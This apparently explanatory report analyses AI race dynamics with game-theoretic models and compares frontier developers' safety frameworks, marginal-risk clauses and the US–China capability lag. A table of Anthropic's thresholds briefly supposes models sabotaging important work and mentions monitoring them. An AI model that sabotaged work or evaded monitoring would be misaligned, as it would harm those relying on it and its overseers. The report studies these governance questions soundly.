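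It also treats the decision as a single event, whereas frontier developers face a similar one every few months and can respond to what the others did last time. Suppose each developer holds as long as the other does, and releases every time after the other has released once. A developer that breaks the pattern gets 6 once and then 3 each time, instead of a steady 4. If $d$ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, it does at least as well by holding when

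$$\frac{4}{1-d} \ge 6 + \frac{3d}{1-d}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

Two patient developers could therefore restrain each other without outside enforcement. This becomes harder if cheating takes time to discover. If B needs two rounds to notice that A has defected, $d$ must be at least 0.82. A developer short of cash, or one that thinks the next model could decide the contest, may not give the future that much weight.

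### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In the two-developer game, each developer either holds or releases its model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead allows degrees of caution in a race between $n$ teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, set by chance between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins.

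The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, at an expected cost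 of $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{so the chance of disaster is} \qquad 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. A high $\mu$ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

When each team knows its own capability $x$ but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of $x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1. When every team knows everything, the most capable team wins and its safety depends on its lead $\Delta$ over the team in second place:

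$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}, \quad \text{up to a maximum of 1}.$$

The leader cuts its precautions just enough that the second team would rather lose than take the even greater risks needed to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

Setting $\mu = 1$ in the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
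|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Having more teams usually increases it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At $\mu = 4$ and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

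Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Frontier developers have short leads and know a good deal about one another from public test scores, a combination that is dangerous in this model.

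The percentages aren't forecasts, however. The model assumes a single race with one winner and no second chance, in which each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. In the actual market, several companies sell frontier models at once, and a company that is second this month may be first the next.

*Racing to the Precipice* also differs from the two-developer game in who a disaster harms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster harms every team equally, since each gets zero. The teams can't pass the harm on to outsiders, yet they still cut corners. When enmity is high, losing the race is almost as bad for a team as a disaster.

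### When a disaster would ruin the developers too

If a disaster would hurt both developers, the game can change from a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. Suppose releasing either model could lead to the same loss of control, this risk would lower each developer's expected payoff by 4, and a second release would add no further risk. If neither releases, each gets 4. If only A releases, A gets 3 and B gets −3. If both release, each gets 0.

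A now does better by holding if B holds (4 against 3), but better by releasing if B releases (0 against −3). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust the other to stay. Both developers do best when both hold, so neither has a reason to release as long as it believes the other will hold.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, works out how likely a disaster has to be for this change to happen. If winning is worth $W$, a disaster costs $D$, its probability is $q$ and nothing happens when neither side builds, then building alone is worth $(1-q)W - qD$. This is worse than mutual restraint once

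$$q > \frac{W}{W + D}.$$

If a competitor thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, it should prefer mutual restraint when the chance of disaster is above 10%. The post concludes that an agreement to stop is possible in principle at much lower risk than people often assume, and that the hard part is making sure the other side complies.

But if B does release, A has no reason to hold, even if the possible disaster is huge. B's release has already exposed A to that disaster, and A still earns 3 more by releasing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that players who share a catastrophe may race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the number of companies also matters. In the model, companies divide their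 resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work. The more companies there are, the more resources each devotes to speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that the second release adds no risk. That assumption is plausible if the danger is that the first sufficiently powerful system escapes control, but much less plausible for misuse, because a second model may have weaker safeguards, reach other users or have published weights. A company that says its release makes no difference because a rival released first needs to show that this is true of its own model.

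Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study what happens when developers can adjust their speed over time. Two profit-seeking companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$. When the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety, a disaster may strike and end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate $\beta$. If $\lambda$ sums up the risk of disaster from racing, what the companies do in equilibrium depends on two cutoffs:

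- when $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the companies can race but can't sustain pacing, which means advancing together no faster than safety does;
- when $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, they may either race or pace;
- when $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is still stable but unconditional racing is not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to $g = 0.9$, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a company gives up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up. Between the cutoffs, both companies would usually prefer to pace, but they can still get stuck in a race that neither can end by slowing down alone.

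In this model, a disaster matters to the AI companies only as lost profit, which limits how reassuring the model is. An attack that killed thousands of people but left the companies in business would do little to make them slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies took any of society's losses into account.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide a new model for a time $L$ before deploying it, it can build a lead of $L(1-g)$ before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to one another. Frontier developers can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to routine releases. Armstrong and colleagues' result may matter more if a single breakthrough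 could decide the race.

Companies may keep racing even when they have good information. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival would never stop. If the companies think this likely enough, they race until disaster strikes. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

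### What people did in a simulated race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company. In every round, players chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development gave a larger immediate payoff and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. An earlier theoretical model in *To regulate or not* (2019) similarly assumes that safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly.

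The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was further ahead won a prize of 100 units. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. At the 90% maximum, two players who chose unsafe development in all nine rounds would each expect about 7 units, compared with 59 if both had always been safe. At the 10% maximum, they would each expect about 61, slightly more than if both had been safe.

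The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But in an analysis that the researchers chose afterwards, players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe had almost twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just done so.

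The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen safely, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to an unsafe choice, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so it can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Players risked only their own winnings, and a developer that passes most of the harm on to others has even less reason to hold back than they did.

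### Reputation, liability, customers and staff

A developer might still hold back if the market rewarded it for doing so. If holding earns goodwill worth $r$ in the two-developer game, releasing is worthwhile only if $3 > 5k + r$. When the developer bears a fifth of the harm ($k = 0.2$), the goodwill must be worth at least 2 to remove the incentive to release, which is half of what the developer earns when both hold. That is a lot to expect, especially since customers may never hear about a model that a company kept back. Reputation should have more effect after an accident that everyone can trace to one company.

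Legal liability raises $k$, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, an expected harm of $5 billion. A company with assets of $100 billion can lose at most $1 billion in expectation, so its share of the harm can't exceed 0.2, even if the courts work perfectly. It would need $300 billion in assets to reach 0.6, the point at which holding the model becomes more profitable than releasing it. Victims would also have to prove that the model had made a difference, which could be difficult if the attacker had used several models. The blogger thezvi calls liability vital but says it "cannot do the job on its own", and Amodei likewise wants regulation as well as liability.

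Customers do press developers to prevent everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model reduces such losses and helps the agency compete, so competition leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

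The provider benefits too, because it can charge more for a safer model, but it has to share that gain with its customers and so may invest too little in safety. Tsoy's analysis also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency cares whether its chatbot invents a refund policy, but has no commercial reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Customers who want reliability may therefore give a developer a strong incentive to fix minor errors but very little to respect its most important thresholds.

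Staff have more influence, because a developer can't replace its best researchers quickly. If enough of them would leave over a reckless release, the developer has more to lose by going ahead. But employees who own shares in the company also stand to gain from the release. In July 2026, according to the references in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement about pacing the frontier. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. They would have had less need to ask for an international effort if they thought their own employer could safely slow down alone.

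### The "race to the top"

Amodei believes that competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push its rivals to copy it. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects with customers and the media, and adds that rivals can adopt safety methods once a company publishes them.

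This reasonably explains how cheap and useful practices spread. If publishing a risk report costs little and attracts good researchers, a company faces no dilemma in publishing one. It is harder to see how the same process would get a company to hold back a profitable model. Amodei himself says that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and presents his strategy as a way to counteract it.

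The two-developer game suggests that the race to the top could do the most good by spreading safeguards that make releases less harmful. If one developer invents a safeguard that cuts the expected harm of each release from 5 to 1, and the other copies it, both still release, but outsiders lose 1.6 instead of 8. The safeguard may even bring the models back under their thresholds, so that both developers can keep their promises without losing business.

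Critics reply that a company has to stay near the front for others to follow its example, and that staying there speeds up the race it is trying to make safer. Thezvi argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws other companies into both races. In the game, a safeguard that removes four fifths of the harm does outsiders no good if the faster race leads to models that are five times as dangerous. Thezvi also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, so a rival that matched them would still not be safe. To a lesser degree, he worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practice matters.

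Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Thezvi takes this as a reason to set the example from second place, or from a tie for first. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much influence a company would lose by dropping back and how much it would slow the others down, neither of which anyone has measured.

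Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy. This is the company's own account, and even if it is accurate, it shows only that one developer made sacrifices, not that its rivals followed. Better evidence for a race to the top would be a rival following another developer's example by holding back a model it could have sold.

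## Rules that let a developer lower its safeguards after a rival's release

Some developers' safety frameworks include a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer relax its requirements because a rival has released, or will release, a comparable model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and released models. If a rival's model gives the public the same dangerous help, a second model may add little risk, however dangerous the help is. A developer that limits only marginal risk can therefore release a model it would have had to hold back if it had built it first.

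### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI introduced its clause in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it that same week. The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system that has High or Critical capability but lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It may then lower the safeguards it requires, but only if it meets four conditions:

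- it rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The adjustment covers only the area in which the rival acted, so a careless release in biology wouldn't justify weaker protection against hacking. OpenAI's capability thresholds also don't change, so a model rated High before the rival's release is still rated High afterwards, but needs less protection.

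The promise to stay more protective than the rival sounds strict, but it allows a lot. Suppose that 100 people want help with a weapon and each of them tries both companies' models. The rival's safeguards stop 90 of them, so ten get help. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 in every 100 attempts, about one more person gets through, for a total of 10.9. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards until they stopped only 91 in 100, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the total would be 18.1, an increase of two thirds. (This assumes that the two companies' safeguards fail independently.)

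OpenAI would have to reject that change because it meaningfully increases the overall risk. The clause therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own estimate of that risk, and the company gives no figure for "meaningfully". A poor measurement would make the condition easier to meet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was unlikely to detect even a doubling of novices' odds of success, and a developer with evidence that weak could honestly report that it had found no meaningful increase.

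A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence about rivals' safeguards. The clause's four conditions don't apply to this step. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but outsiders might still struggle to tell how much a rival's model influenced the verdict.

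The clause, like the rest of version 2, appears to still be in force in December 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* report on the planned rewrite but don't mention the clause. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's chief scientist mentioned preparing for similar developments outside the company, which could be a reason to tighten the clause or to loosen it.

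There is also no sign that OpenAI has invoked the clause, and using it properly would require a public announcement. OpenAI said it released Astra because its safeguards were good enough, not because a rival had made them less useful.

The legal framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 has no clause allowing it to lower its safeguards after a rival's release. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk is above the acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable under the legal framework. European rules, however, make some allowance for models judged similarly safe to others.

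### Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for each capability threshold. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons needed Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

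*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The pledge was strictest for Level 4, whose requirements Anthropic had not yet worked out.

A note in the old policy also allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 rewrite made this exception the starting point of the policy.

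### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic uses the industry recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table summarises both lists, using Anthropic's later revised wording for the thresholds.

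| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the present Level 3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons | Extend the same protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with much stronger security against theft |
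| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | Report on what the models can do, how they behave and how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Fund ambitious security research, keep full records of AI development, test models' behaviour and publish the results for outside review | Make a strong argument covering users backed by leading states, the company's own staff up to its chief executive, and the models themselves |

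Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee safety on its own. The difference between the two lists is therefore largest for the most dangerous models, where the old pledge would have mattered most.

GovAI stresses that dropping the pledge did not weaken any protection already in use. Anthropic also added a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the risks of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those risks. It must also maintain a public roadmap of safety goals. It grades itself publicly on those goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

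### When a lead over competitors matters

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one, it will wait until it can strongly argue that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

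Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Competitive pressure is greatest in that situation, which may be common because the lead changes so often. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Version 3.0 defined "highly capable" narrowly, as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that made novel biological weapons much easier to develop, but didn't speed up AI progress that much, would not trigger either promise. Anthropic would still apply its planned safeguards to that model and report on its risks, but the policy would not require it to wait until it had met its own recommendation to the industry.

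The policy also has a procedure for arguing from marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on rivals' models to justify going ahead, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must approve it too.

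OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's procedure have different weaknesses. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it cites. Anthropic makes no such promise when it argues from marginal risk, but it must admit that the total risk is high even if its own share is small, and it must persuade people other than its chief executive. That admission could embarrass the company into caution, but does not oblige it to stop.

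### Anthropic's reasons, and four later versions

Anthropic's main reason is the collective-action problem in theories of AI races. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

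When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons from its experience with the old one. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that better models had appeared by the time the studies finished.

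Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that security that could stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

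These reasons support different changes. The RAND finding is a good argument against promising that level of security by a particular date, but it does not show that a company should keep building models that need such security. Ambiguous tests are a reason for caution, and Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Only the argument about rivals directly supports dropping the pause, but Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

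That argument also depends on Anthropic reducing the total risk by continuing to compete. It might do so if its models take customers from less careful companies and its research makes everyone's models safer, but its releases might also push rivals to move faster. A pause could also have helped create the consensus that Anthropic found missing, because governments might take a company's warning more seriously if it were giving up revenue. No company had tested this with models as dangerous as those the old pledge was written for.

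Anthropic has since revised the policy four times without restoring the pledge to pause. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be current as of December.

- **Version 3.1 (2 April)** added that Anthropic may pause in situations its promises don't cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic called the changes in this version mostly clarifications.
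- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** redefined the threshold for novel weapons. A model now reaches it if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.
- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** changed the threshold for automated research and reduced the number of staff guaranteed a completely unredacted Risk Report from nearly everyone to at least 200.

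The change to the research threshold matters most for the promises to delay, because it also redefines "highly capable". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the rise. If progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, and AI only kept it at its old speed, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be met on that ground because the overall speed had not changed. Anthropic chose this result deliberately, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

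### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has allowed itself similar flexibility, but in much less detail. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them. The company added that whether it adopted these safeguards might depend on whether others did. It did not specify how it would decide that others had fallen short, or promise to stay safer than they were.

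Meta made the comparison part of the threshold. Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, a model reaches the critical level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Meta then stops development if it can't reduce the risk. But if "uniquely" means compared with everything available at the time, only the first model with a dangerous ability can reach that level. Meta could release a later model with the same ability without relaxing any rule, so it would have no change to announce.

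OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Unlike Meta, OpenAI fixes its baseline at the tools available around 2021, so a rival's new model doesn't alter the comparison.

### The case for taking rivals into account

Suppose a rival has published the weights of a model that gives full help with a particular kind of attack, and every would-be attacker can run it. Another developer has a filter that stops 99 in 100 dangerous requests. The filter now protects nobody, because the attackers will use the open model, but it still blocks some legitimate requests. If it wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the ten million that the developer receives each day, that is 10,000 requests a day from people who want help with their research or with repairing their software. Keeping the filter would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

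The developer would lose even more by withholding the whole model, including some of the money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. A rule that requires this sacrifice regardless of the benefit looks more like a gesture than a way to protect people.

An open exception may also be more honest than a strict rule that a company quietly evades. AI Lab Watch welcomed OpenAI's clause partly for this reason, because it could make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. The blog did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought a promise to make that claim publicly, with supporting information, was better than no promise.

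This case is strongest when the rival's model is equally capable, just as easy to use and already available to the people who might misuse it. Those conditions often don't hold. If 20 of the 100 attackers lacked the computers or skill to run the open model, the filter would still stop nearly all of those 20 from getting help. A weaker filter that stopped only half of requests would let about ten more attackers get help.

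### Small increases that add up

Even if every developer applies such a rule honestly, the total risk can become intolerable. Suppose that the yearly risk of a catastrophe from all the models on the market starts at 1%, and society will tolerate up to 5%. Each developer follows a rule that its release may add no more than one percentage point to the risk it finds. After $n$ releases, the risk can reach

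$$R_n = 1\% + n \times 1\%.$$

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Second | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Third | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Fourth | 4% | 5% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Fifth | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 5 points |

The fifth release exceeds society's limit even though every developer has followed its own rule. The fifth developer can truthfully say that its model adds no more risk than the first one did. A proportional rule would only postpone the problem. If each release could raise the existing risk by a fifth, the ninth would take it past 5%.

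When developers decide how much protection a dangerous model needs, their marginal-risk rules count each release as part of the baseline for the next, so the baseline rises as more dangerous models come out. When they measure capabilities, they avoid this problem by fixing the baseline to a past year. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons takes as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

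A fixed baseline would stop the fifth release in the example, but this may be unfair, because the first four developers would have used up the whole allowance and the fifth would have to hold back a model no more dangerous than theirs. Developers that foresaw this would have another reason to release quickly. The developers could instead divide the four points among themselves, but no company can decide its rivals' shares, and each would need to know how much risk the others had added.

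Marginal-risk clauses also extend the effect of one careless release. Suppose a careless developer's model raises risk by one point, and three other developers respond by relaxing their safeguards, each adding another half point. The careless release has then led to a total increase of 2.5 points. Each of the three might consider its own half point too small to be a meaningful increase, especially if its estimate was uncertain by more than that.

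### Closed models and open weights

The baseline can also fall if developers withdraw models or repair their safeguards. If the first two models in the example were closed and their developers withdrew them, the risk after the fifth release would drop from 6% to 4%. If those two developers had published the weights, the risk would stay at 6% unless society found other defences.

A closed rival's lapse may therefore justify only a temporary change. The rival might fix its filters within days, and a developer that had lowered its own would then be adding risk that no longer existed elsewhere. OpenAI's clause treats open and closed rivals alike and doesn't include a rule for when the company must restore its safeguards. A better clause would require the company to check regularly whether its reason for lowering them still held.

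AI Lab Watch considers the misuse of closed models relatively low-stakes, because a developer can withdraw a model after clear misuse and will probably notice small incidents before a large one. This argument is stronger for repeated cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because withdrawing a model doesn't stop people it has already helped, and the first serious incident could be an epidemic.

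Developers should be most cautious about using a rival's closed model to justify publishing weights. Suppose a closed model is already giving dangerous help, and another company publishes an equally capable open-weight model because its marginal risk seems small. A month later, the first company fixes its safeguards. The open model is now the main source of the danger, and its developer can't recall the published weights.

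## Rival developers in other countries

An American developer might accept a rule that made every American company hold back dangerous models, yet object that the rule would not bind companies abroad. In practice the objection is about China, whose developers come closest to the American frontier. It makes three claims:

- a Chinese developer will soon build a model with the same dangerous abilities;
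- it will release that model with weaker safeguards;
- the world will be better off if an American developer releases first.

A developer that cites China to justify crossing its own threshold needs three things to be true. The Chinese model must be close to release, because otherwise the developer has time to improve its safeguards. The Chinese model must also have weaker safeguards, or it matters less who releases first. Finally, an American release must reduce the harm that the Chinese model will do, because otherwise releasing first only makes the harm start sooner.

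### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average lag is six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than close enough that chance could explain the difference.

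Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. The comparison also leaves out some of the leading American companies' best models, because the companies don't always release them.

The lag in hacking ability is similar. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On a simulated company network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns that these results don't support conclusions about other abilities. The results also don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

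Later tests suggest that the second warning was sensible. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests but was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3.

So a Chinese developer will probably match an American model at hacking within a year. None of these figures measures how long a Chinese model would take to match an American one at helping a novice make a virus, so a developer worried about biological weapons can't assume the hacking estimate applies.

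### What a lag means for a pause

If a developer withholds a finished model but goes on improving it, its technical lead need not shrink at all. It loses customers and revenue, and a rival may be the first to sell the ability, but the rival gains no ground in research. A developer that stops development does lose some of its lead. Suppose the lead is $L$ months, the stop lasts $P$ months, and the rival continues at a fraction $r$ of its usual speed. Then

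$$\text{remaining lead} = L - rP.$$

The table gives the remaining lead in months. A negative number means that the rival is ahead.

| Length of the stop | 4-month lead, rival at full speed | 4-month lead, rival at half speed | 7-month lead, rival at full speed | 7-month lead, rival at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 months | −2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 months | −8 | −2 | −5 | 1 |

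A two-month stop would not use up the lead in any column, but three in a year would use up as much of it as one six-month stop. A year-long stop would use up the lead in every column except the last.

If the leading developers stopped, a rival's speed would depend on how much it learns from them. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models by training on their outputs. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the accusation is right, withholding a model from the public also makes it harder to copy. The companies that complain most about distillation therefore have an extra reason to expect a delayed release to slow their Chinese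 rivals.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He does not propose that American developers stop completely, but if they did so for 12 months, a seven-month lead would survive only if Chinese developers slowed to less than 58% of their usual speed. For a 24-month stop, Chinese developers would have to slow to less than 29%. This is probably why he wants restrictions on chip sales to China alongside a slowdown at home.

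Competition from China matters less when one American company is deciding whether to delay one model, because its closest competitors are also American. The lead among frontier models changes so often that a company that delays by two months will probably lose its place to another American company well before a Chinese one catches up. Chinese competition is therefore a serious objection to a long halt by the whole American industry, but a weak reason for one company to refuse a two-month delay.

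### When the rival publishes the weights

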